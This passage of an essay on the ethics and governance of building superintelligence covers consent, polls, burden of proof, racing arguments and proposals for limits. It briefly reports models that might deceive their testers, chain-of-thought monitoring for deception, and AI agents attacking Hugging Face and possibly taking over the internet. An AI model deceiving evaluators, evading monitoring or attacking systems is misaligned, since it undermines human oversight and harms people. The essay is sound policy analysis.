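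Häggström substitutes democratic consent for individual consent. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and in August 2025 he thought neither condition was met. AI has since become more prominent in American politics. Common Dreams reported that opposition to local data centres had come to dominate the 2026 election season, but voting against a data centre does not show what a voter thinks about the risk of extinction. Häggström thinks companies would need democratic consent even if their AI were safe, because success would disrupt every kind of work and transform society.

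A democratic decision would still override the people who voted against it, and an American election would leave out about 96% of the people at risk. But a democratic decision has advantages over one made inside a company, because opponents could argue their case beforehand and vote out the government before the launch. Most people accept being bound by laws they dislike on roughly these terms.

### Polls on superintelligence

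Nobody has held an election of that kind, so the closest evidence comes from polls, nearly all of them American. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults. The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the results. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. In September, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed.

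| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | How should companies develop superhuman AI? | 64% never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable; 5% as quickly as possible |
| AI Policy Institute | Should companies wait to build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control? | 82% agree; 8% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation? | 63% ban; 17% no regulation |
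| AI Policy Institute | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban; 66% standards |
| Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams | Should Congress pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence? | 68% support; 25% oppose |

Support for a ban depends on what alternatives people are offered. It falls from 63% to 21% when people can choose mandatory standards instead, and the AI Policy Institute itself interprets the 63% as opposition to having no rules. Data for Progress asked only whether people supported the bill, so its 68% may include many who would accept strict standards instead. The bill also combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, and it defines superintelligence partly by an ability to resist shutdown, which few people would want in any machine.

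The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of U.S. adults want superhuman AI delayed or prohibited. That figure includes the 30% who would never allow it. The rest, about 34% of adults, might accept it once it is proven safe.

The 82% figure comes from a statement that included no drawback, and people tend to agree with statements that sound prudent. Gallup's survey did include one, and 80% of American adults still wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% preferred speed. Gallup asked about AI in general, so the result shows only that most American adults still want rules for AI when a drawback is mentioned.

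Consent should also be informed. Bryson Gillette described superhuman AI to respondents before asking about it, and warned them that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The firm also tested their knowledge of current AI. Among the 24% who scored highest, 79% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest, so ignorance does not explain the worry. Yet 52% of respondents who worked in AI supported unrestricted development, more than in any other group the firm lists. They are probably a small part of the sample, but they are close to the work and have an interest in seeing it continue.

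None of these polls offered people the trade that Bostrom analyses. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes that people now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 58% considered an end to disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 66% considered possible extinction a good reason not to. Respondents did not have to choose between the two and were given no probability, so Decker's claim is untested.

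The polls suggest that most Americans want developers to meet conditions before anyone builds superintelligence, but they do not show a stable majority for a permanent ban. They also show little support for letting companies decide on their own. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, international scientific organisations came first and technology companies fourth.

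### Who has to prove what?

If nobody can obtain everyone's consent, much depends on what should happen while the evidence is unclear. Häggström thinks developers must show convincingly, before they deploy a model, that the risk is small. He also thinks their current tests cannot show it, for three reasons:

- No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet.
- Because a model might deceive its testers, they can trust the results only if they already have reason to trust the model.
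- Staff must run the model inside the company to test it, before they know that running it is safe.

Drug companies face versions of the first and third problems, since a trial exposes volunteers to a drug before anyone knows how safe it is. The second is specific to AI, because a drug does not work differently when it is being tested. Häggström's objection would be much weaker if researchers could check a model's goals without relying on its behaviour.

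In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) also puts the burden of proof on developers, but he argues from evolution. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion, all without general intelligence. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy themselves. In past mass extinctions, small bodies and varied diets helped animals survive, and Klotz finds no sign that intelligence did. Large-brained mammals face a higher risk of extinction today, partly because they have fewer young. He concludes that the long-term value of general intelligence is unproven, and that even a well-aligned AGI might create dangers faster than anyone could manage them.

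Klotz then applies the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone precautions against serious or irreversible harm. He thinks this means that those who want to build AGI must show that the risks are manageable, and that their opponents do not have to show that the risks are unmanageable. He does not think the principle prohibits AGI.

The evolutionary evidence supports this only weakly. Klotz admits that he compares humans with lineages that happened to survive, and that many others without general intelligence died out. He also compares one young species with whole groups of species, and mammals as a group are far older than 300,000 years. The objection he finds most compelling is that only an intelligent species could deflect an asteroid or deliberately prevent some other mass extinction. He replies that no species has yet prevented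 its own extinction, and that humans have so far created such dangers faster than they have learned to control them. His conclusion about the burden of proof does not depend on this biology, because the possibility of an irreversible catastrophe is enough to invoke the principle.

A harder problem for the principle is that the deaths during a delay, which Bostrom stresses, are also irreversible. Those who favour precaution therefore need a reason to treat these deaths differently from the harm a launch might cause. One reason is that a company would be responsible for the deaths its launch caused, but is not responsible for deaths from old age. Another is that humanity can end a delay whenever it likes, though that would not help those who had already died.

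Aaronson cites the opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s as a warning. They felt certain that they were preventing disaster, but by his account they made nuclear plants so expensive that the world burned more fossil fuel, which contributed to climate change. The example shows that demanding proof of safety can be dangerous if nobody considers the harm of going without the technology, though it doesn't show that AI is safe.

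### Risks that societies already accept

Decker argues that anyone who objects on principle to endangering others is a hypocrite, since any of us might run somebody over on the way to work or give a friend the flu. Once people start arguing about which risks are small enough, he says, they have accepted that consequences decide the matter. That conclusion does not follow, because a person can hold that a small risk is permissible only under fair rules, and that a large one is wrong even when the average outcome is good.

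Driving is acceptable partly because most people who bear the risk also benefit from cars and trucks, and because governments license drivers and set speed limits, which voters can press to change. An injured pedestrian can claim compensation, and society survives even the worst crash and can learn from it. In medicine, patients can refuse treatment, and regulators require evidence before a company may sell a new drug. Factories endanger neighbours who never agreed to the risk, but governments can fine them or close them down. A launch that might cause extinction meets few of these conditions, because extinction would leave nobody to compensate and no opportunity to improve the rules afterwards.

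Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to introduce the printing press, electricity or cars, all of which caused great upheaval. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he says that critics who belittle AI's abilities but still want to halt it would be more consistent if they also said that Europe should have paused the printing press to avert its religious wars. For everyone else, he thinks, the question is whether AI poses a risk without parallel in history. If it does, the precedents of printing and electricity give little guidance.

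A commenter on *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* similarly objected that the post's argument would also condemn industrialisation, but saw two reasons to treat AGI differently. Armies and police would have to rely on AGI to remain effective, so a fault in alignment could lead to a coup. AI may also advance so quickly that a company that speeds it up brings the benefits forward by only months or years, while leaving laws and institutions less time to adapt. On that reasoning, a delay of six months would be easy to justify, but a delay of ten years could be justified only by the threat of catastrophic or irreversible harm.

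### The atomic bomb and the atmosphere

Scientists have faced a decision like this at least once before. During the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, physicists worried that the heat of an explosion might make nuclei in the air react with one another. If those reactions released enough energy to set off more, they could spread through the whole atmosphere and end life on Earth. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that chance.

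Three of the project's physicists, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, set out the calculations in a report. They compared the energy the reactions would release with the energy the hot air would radiate away. The losses were always greater, so the fire would go out. But in their last sentence they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

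Häggström uses this sentence to argue that the project went ahead with the first nuclear test, in July 1945, before it had settled the question. He sees a parallel in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged there that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and added that the risks needed further research, but released it anyway. However, the physicists' report dates from 1946, after the test, so its last sentence is poor evidence of how certain they were beforehand. In a 1991 interview quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, recalled that Konopinski's work had settled the question. This is a second-hand report of a memory more than 45 years old, but it does not suggest that Bethe had lasting doubts.

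The precedent is most applicable to AI on the question of consent. A small group made a decision that could have affected everyone on Earth, and wartime secrecy prevented the public from even objecting.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to proof. The physicists could compare two quantities under laws they understood, and their result held at any air temperature. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do. The physicists also thought the danger very unlikely, whereas Häggström reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at between 10% and 25% in 2023. By Compton's standard, a developer who believed that figure would have to stop, even if a worse actor might then develop the technology first.

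## Does it matter morally if someone else would build it anyway?

Some people who believe that AI could cause human extinction are building it anyway. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, named two reasons: commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Commercial pressure explains why a company continues but does not justify it. Fear of competitors might, and people appeal to it in three ways that they often run together:

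- Stopping changes nothing, because others will continue (the replaceability argument).
- A careful developer should get there before a careless one (the careful-developer argument).
- A hostile country must not get there first (the argument from rival states).

The replaceability argument holds only if the outcome would be much the same whoever built superintelligence. It therefore conflicts with the other two arguments, which hold only if it matters a great deal who builds it.

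### Would stopping change anything?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who left Google DeepMind in 2026, clearly states the argument that someone else would build AGI anyway, but he does not think it excuses anyone. In NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*, he asked: if OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped, how long would it take a company that saw no need to slow down to catch up? He suggested Meta, DeepSeek or SpaceX as that company. In the same interview, he said OpenAI and Anthropic should each slow down on their own.

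A dispute over military AI shows how quickly a replacement can appear. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its contract terms against lethal autonomous weapons and AI surveillance. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic refused and that OpenAI announced its own deal on the day of the deadline. News of a Google deal followed in April. Turner concedes that even if Google had insisted on strict limits, the Pentagon would have rejected them and xAI would still have supplied its models. But a company that sells access to an existing model is much easier to replace than one that might build the first superintelligence, because few companies could build it and the next one might take longer.

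Even a developer that is very likely to be replaceable can do a lot of good by stopping. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the total risk of extinction from AI is 20%. If one developer withdraws, there is a 90% chance that its rivals fill the gap and nothing changes, and a 10% chance that the risk falls to 18%. For eight billion people, the withdrawal saves

0.10 × 0.02 × 8 billion = 16 million expected lives.

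The result changes sign if the replacement is likely to be worse. Suppose there is still a 10% chance that the risk falls to 18%, but also a 30% chance that a less careful company takes over and raises it to 21%. The withdrawal now costs

(0.30 × 0.01 − 0.10 × 0.02) × 8 billion = 8 million expected lives.

With effects of this size, withdrawing does harm on average if the chance of a less careful replacement is above 20%. These numbers are also invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The developer may know its rivals better than most outsiders do, but it also has the most to gain from concluding that they are less careful.

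Withdrawal could also delay the benefits. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, so 16 million lives is about three months of deaths. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, a delay of more than three months might lose more lives than it saved. But the easier a developer is to replace, the less delay its withdrawal causes. A company therefore can't take credit for future cures while claiming that the risk would exist without it.

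### The careful developer

In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) thinks the debate over whether anyone should pursue AGI is urgent, but says that several well-funded organisations whose goals are poorly aligned with humanity's wellbeing will continue more or less unhindered. He concludes that better-intentioned developers should not hold back too much, so that their systems can at least act as a counterbalance. This is a fairly modest version of the argument, since a counterbalance might only need to be close behind the leader.

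A more ambitious version of the argument is that a careful company should lead and use its lead to make the system safe. That would probably require a much longer lead than the few months Bostrom thinks any developer has.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, says that its staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no one else will act responsibly. He objects in his resignation thread that trying to solve alignment at such speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". Even if it is better for a careful developer to win the race than a careless one, an agreement to slow down may be better than either outcome.

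Another problem is that a careful company adds a competitor to the race. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. One of them, Benjamin Mann, said they had felt that safety was not OpenAI's priority when it mattered, according to El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas*. The two companies now compete for the lead. Anthropic may have both raised safety standards and sped up the race, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

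Competition could also make a careful company less careful. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat rivals, but he expected the pressure to make companies "skip steps in the oversight process". Anthropic had already dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards fell short. The careful-developer argument no longer applies once a company is as careless as its rivals, so a company that relies on that argument should be able to say what would make it stop.

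The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Marks said that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a careful developer might be only slightly less likely to cause a catastrophe than a careless one. Nolan reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI hope more powerful models will help solve the problem, but they would have to build those models first.

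### A rival state

President Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown on the grounds that American companies would lose to China, according to NDTV. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defended military contracts on broader grounds in an interview that Turner quotes. He said that the world has become more dangerous and that people can no longer take it for granted that democratic values will win. The same reasoning applies more strongly to superintelligence, which a dictatorship might use to make its rule permanent.

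This argument applies even if the rival is no worse at alignment, because a state could control its superintelligence perfectly and use it to oppress people. But winning the race helps only if the winner can control what it builds. As Turner told NDTV, "No one's going to benefit if we build some out-of-control, superintelligent AI", so Xi Jinping and Donald Trump should both want to coordinate.

Whether racing is worthwhile depends partly on how bad it would be for the rival to win. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that without a race there is a 10% risk of extinction and that, if humanity survives, the rival has a 50% chance of dominating the world. Racing cuts the rival's chance to 20% but raises the risk of extinction to 20%. The overall probability of domination then falls by 29 percentage points, from 45% to 16%, while the risk of extinction rises by 10. Racing is better only if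 domination is more than about a third as bad as extinction. Judging by his view of the atomic bomb, Compton would presumably have chosen not to race.

Turner also objects to how companies use the argument. Even if a democracy must have advanced AI to survive, that does not mean a company should agree to everything its government asks for. Google could have agreed to the uses that help the United States compete with China and refused others, such as mass surveillance.

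The argument also depends on what the rival is doing. Van Belle compares AGI developers with the American physicists who feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany had given up the attempt. Coxon warned that excessive fear of OpenAI and China can become an excuse for moving faster.

### The race as a collective action problem

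Two developers may race even if both would prefer that everyone slow down. The table below gives made-up payoffs for developers A and B, with A's first in each pair. Higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does not solve it, because each developer still gains by breaking the promise.

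Now suppose racing against a restrained rival is worth 2 instead of 4, because the winner might lose control of its own superintelligence. A then does better by racing only if B races. This is a stag hunt, a game in which holding back is best for each side as long as it trusts the other to do the same. If p is the probability that B holds back, A gets 3p on average by holding back and 2p + (1 − p) by racing, so holding back is better when p is above one half.

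Developers that disagree about the risk may also disagree about the payoff from winning the race. One that thinks it could easily control a superintelligence might value winning at 4, while a more worried one values it at 2. The confident developer then races whatever the other does, and the worried one does better by racing too. A single developer that underestimates the danger can start a race among others that would have preferred to wait.

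An agreement that lets each side check on the other would help in both games. In the stag hunt, verification may be enough, because a developer that can see its rival holding back has no reason to race. The prisoner's dilemma also needs a penalty. If inspectors have probability d of catching a developer that races, and the penalty lowers its payoff by F, racing is worth 4 − dF against a restrained rival and 1 − dF against a racing one. Holding back is better in both cases when dF is greater than 1. With a penalty of 2, inspectors would have to catch more than half of all violations.

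Public statements are weak evidence of which game the companies are playing, because in both versions each developer does better if the other holds back. Calling for a general slowdown is therefore in a developer's interest even if it intends to cheat. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that he favoured voluntary steps to slow development and binding rules for all companies. Two days later, Nolan reported, OpenAI told journalists that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Pachocki may still have been sincere, because a developer that wants everyone to slow down may race as long as others are racing.

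Their employees may be easier to believe, since some of them would lose from a slowdown. Nolan reported that more than 1,300 people at frontier developers signed a letter in July calling for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. Coxon thinks agreements between American companies are more achievable now that OpenAI's agents have attacked the AI company Hugging Face, but he does not think the world is on track to prevent a global race.

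The table includes only the developers' payoffs. The rest of humanity bears most of the risk but has no part in the decision, so an outcome that suits both companies could still be unacceptable.

### Complicity

Whether a person makes a difference is not the only thing that matters morally. Suppose ten people shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and any one shot would have killed him. Each shooter can truthfully say that the prisoner would have died anyway. If this were a full excuse, no one would be responsible for his death.

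A researcher is complicit if she knowingly contributes to a wrong that others commit. Her share of the blame depends on how much her work helps, how much she knows about the danger and how much she would have to give up to refuse. Someone who makes models more capable contributes more directly than someone who looks for their faults. But safety researchers can contribute too, because their work makes models easier to sell and improves the company's reputation. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox* claims that AI companies will try to keep worried staff because it is "good business to be seen caring about not killing everyone".

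None of this shows that building general AI is wrong. If it is permissible for a company to impose the risk, its employees are not complicit in wrongdoing. But someone who thinks the project is wrong needs a better reason to take part than that someone else would do her job.

This excuse is even weaker for people who have promised not to take part. In 2018 Hassabis, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and others pledged not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argues that Google's deal with the Pentagon appears to violate the pledge, because Google gave up its ability to restrict how the military uses its AI. He thinks the honest options for those who signed are to explain why staying is consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer hold it, or quit. They can't justify staying by saying that someone else would build the weapons, because their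 promise was about their own conduct.

### Working on safety from the inside

The best reason for a safety researcher to join a frontier developer is to study the most capable models and influence how the company trains them. Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thought this might be the most useful thing he could do for AI safety, though he considers the existential risk substantial and supports restraint in developing more capable systems.

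Hubinger has also stayed at Anthropic. He wrote in a post that he believed the company "is trying its best", according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, but he did not explain there why he stayed.

Replaceability also matters for safety researchers, who do good in a job only to the extent that it would otherwise be done worse. A researcher adds little by taking a post that an equally able and committed colleague would have filled, but she may add a lot if the company would have left it empty or hired someone less cautious. The Algorithmic Bridge predicts that as cautious employees leave, the colleagues who remain will rush towards superhuman AI.

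Hassabis, who holds a more senior position, defends staying. When he and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they sought formal guarantees of safety. He later decided that earning Google's trust was more useful, because someone "at the table" can help decide a safety issue when it comes up. He doubted that even a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis.

Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and with his shares and friendships at stake. He also asks what Hassabis's influence has achieved. The Pentagon deal allows use for "any lawful government purpose". It includes wording against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner says it is not binding, and the deal gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse.

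Google's record is more mixed than this deal suggests. Under pressure from employees, it adopted principles in 2018 that ruled out AI for weapons, and it dropped a bid for a $10 billion contract. It removed the ban in 2025, but in February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon competition for drone-swarm technology after an internal ethics review. People inside a company can therefore sometimes influence it, although Google's employees could not keep the ban in place. Turner was closely involved in the Pentagon dispute, and he acknowledges that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations.

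Turner also points out that a company can undo its researchers' safety work by the way it deploys a model. One of the best available checks for deception is to read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. He expects that, by default, no trained staff would do this on military computers cut off from Google. A researcher might therefore develop a good monitoring method that nobody uses where the stakes are highest.

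### Refusing to take part

Turner doubted that Google would care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit. He thought it might listen to a few people who were hard to replace, but expected them to struggle to act together. If several of them threatened to leave, the company could offer the most senior a $15 million bonus to stay. Once a few accepted, the others would doubt that quitting could achieve anything.

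He therefore concentrated on persuading Dean alone. Because the final deal contained no binding limits, Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign. Dean left a few months later to start a company, and no public information connects his departure with the Pentagon. So the episode does not show whether one indispensable person could have stopped the deal.

A researcher whose work is easy to replace can still have influence by speaking publicly. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, but his resignation thread drew more than 115 million views. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar responded by promoting their superintelligence bill, according to ABC Color's *Políticos y expertos alertan de riesgos de la IA* (2026). This shows that he drew attention, but not yet that he changed policy.

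Coxon also gave up money, which makes his warning more credible. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reported that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, but that he still held shares in OpenAI. He later pledged to donate his equity, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

Researchers leave AI companies for different reasons. El Observador compiled a list of public departures from OpenAI and Anthropic, and *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes a more recent resignation.

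| Person | Employer and date of leaving | Stated reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Lost confidence that its leaders would act responsibly around the time of AGI | El Observador |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Products had taken priority over safety | El Observador |
| Richard Ngo | OpenAI, November 2024 | Found it hard to trust that his work there would benefit the world | El Observador |
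| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Constant pressure to set aside what matters most; he gave no examples | El Observador |
| Caitlin Kalinowski | OpenAI, March 2026 | Its Pentagon deal needed more deliberation about surveillance and lethal autonomy | El Observador |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind, June 2026, announced in July | Its Pentagon deal had no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance | Turner |
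| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Companies are racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" | Coxon |
| Sofia Liguori | Google DeepMind, reported in October 2026 | Current military contracts | Biddle |

Kalinowski, Turner and Liguori left over military uses of AI, so their resignations are not evidence that they considered superintelligence too dangerous to build. The table is also weak evidence of how common any of these views is among researchers, because people who stay rarely publish their reasons and some who leave give none.

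Turner tried to persuade Google DeepMind from the inside before he refused to keep working there. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he concludes that society cannot rely on ethically motivated people to stand firm. He wants binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that a company cannot quietly dissolve, and eventually legislation.

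## What do those who want limits propose, and what is said against them?

Proposals to limit AI range from a worldwide ban on more capable systems to a wait of a few weeks between models. They also differ in when the limit would end and who would decide to lift it.

### A worldwide ban

Yudkowsky and Soares propose the broadest limits. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for a treaty under which governments would prevent anyone from building more capable general AI. Anyone with more than a set number of advanced chips, perhaps as few as eight of the best from 2024, would have to keep them where international inspectors could monitor them. Governments would also outlaw research into more efficient training methods, and would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. The ban would last until the governments in the treaty decided that people knew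 how to align a superintelligence.

In 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that such a ban was impractical. They wrote that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail, according to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*. They pointed out that building AI was getting cheaper every year and that more and more groups were doing it.

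Supporters of a ban can reply that few factories make advanced chips and that large data centres are hard to hide. But these facts make a ban easier to enforce only while dangerous training needs many chips. If it takes 10,000 chips today and better methods halve the number each year, it would take about ten after ten years. A lasting ban would therefore have to suppress research as well as hardware, and research is much harder to monitor.

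### Tools without AGI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, objects in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) to AI systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He would still allow many other kinds of advanced AI, including highly capable but narrow programs that predict the shapes of proteins, and self-driving cars, which are autonomous but also narrow. He would cap the computing power for training a model at 10²⁷ operations and for running one at 10²⁰ operations per second. Governments would enforce the caps through law and controls built into chips, and would have to agree internationally before raising them.

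He gives his reasons in a chapter called *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*. Safeguards can make a model refuse to help build a bomb, but they do nothing about mass unemployment or concentrated power, which would come from uses that companies allow. Aguirre also argues that a race to AGI can end in only four ways:

- An agreement or outside force stops it.
- One side wins and stops the others.
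- The racers destroy one another's ability to continue.
- Several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

To win the race to AGI, a country would have to prevent every rival from building it too. Rivals with nuclear weapons would have a strong reason to sabotage or attack that country first. If this is right, winning is worth much less than most of those racing think, even if the winner fully controls its AI. The argument is weaker if rivals could not tell that anyone was about to win, which is quite possible when experts disagree about whether AGI already exists.

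Aguirre's categories are also hard to separate in practice. A general model that only answers questions becomes an agent once someone connects it to other software and lets it act. Companies already sell such agents, so a strict version of his proposal could require them to withdraw those products.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, proposes prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would not cover AGI. Signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) would prohibit superintelligence on similar terms. It has support well beyond AI research, from organisations including the American Federation of Teachers,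 the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America.

Requiring scientific consensus addresses the danger, and requiring public support addresses the lack of consent, which Häggström thinks would matter even if the AI were safe.

It is hard to know which training run would produce a superintelligence. If recursive self-improvement were fast, a developer could intend to build AGI and end up with something far more capable. A prohibition on superintelligence would therefore need a safety margin, and a wide margin would ban much of what Aguirre wants to ban.

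### Limits that rise over time

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future, and they asked other developers to make the same commitment. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes their two principles: the limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

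Altman and Brockman think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. People who cannot follow a system's reasoning cannot check its work, and may not notice when they have asked for the wrong thing.

Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that those who want limits say laboratories should not decide alone how much smarter than people AI may become. In June, OpenAI had argued that "democratic governments" must ultimately determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the November proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

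The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). To measure capability, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n pieces of text that actually came next, its perplexity is

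(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores from different companies are hard to compare. One reason is that companies split text into pieces differently. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/16. The perplexity is 16 if the word counts as one piece, but 4 if it counts as two pieces with a probability of 1/4 each, although the model is no better. Pachocki also accepts that perplexity does not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. No score corresponds to human intelligence, so somebody would still have to decide what counts as too far above it.

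### Slowing down without stopping

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants AI development to continue at a slower pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for his change of mind in September. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

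1. Companies admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

His second essay, on 30 November, turned to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can change the odds. He proposes five principles, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out in detail:

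1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They also report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
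3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable model may not help develop its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. An agency can extend the wait.
5. **Pacing.** An agency blocks models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

The law would apply only to frontier developers. American states could pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

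The speed limit would cap how many generations of AI models could be built in a year. Suppose the first new model takes 12 months to build, and each one is so good at research that the next takes half as long. The times would be 12 months, 6, 3 and so on, so in theory endless generations could fit into two years. If each model had to wait 90 days before helping with the next, there could be only about four generations a year. A 60-day wait would allow about six. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That would allow 26.

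The wait limits the number of advances in AI each year but not their size. A company could also keep using its previous model in the meantime. The exception for safety work may be hard to police, because research into how a model reasons can make the next one safer and more capable.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow automated AI research, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Its signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The letter would not stop anything by itself, so someone who opposes a slowdown today could sign it, which helps to explain why so many did. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026).

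### Who would know when to go further?

A temporary limit needs a condition for ending it that people outside the companies can check. Otherwise a developer could declare the condition met too early, or opponents of AI could deny forever that anyone had met it.

| Proposal | Who would enforce it | Condition for going further | Could an outsider check the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Governments, under a treaty | People know how to align a superintelligence | No, because there is no agreed proof |
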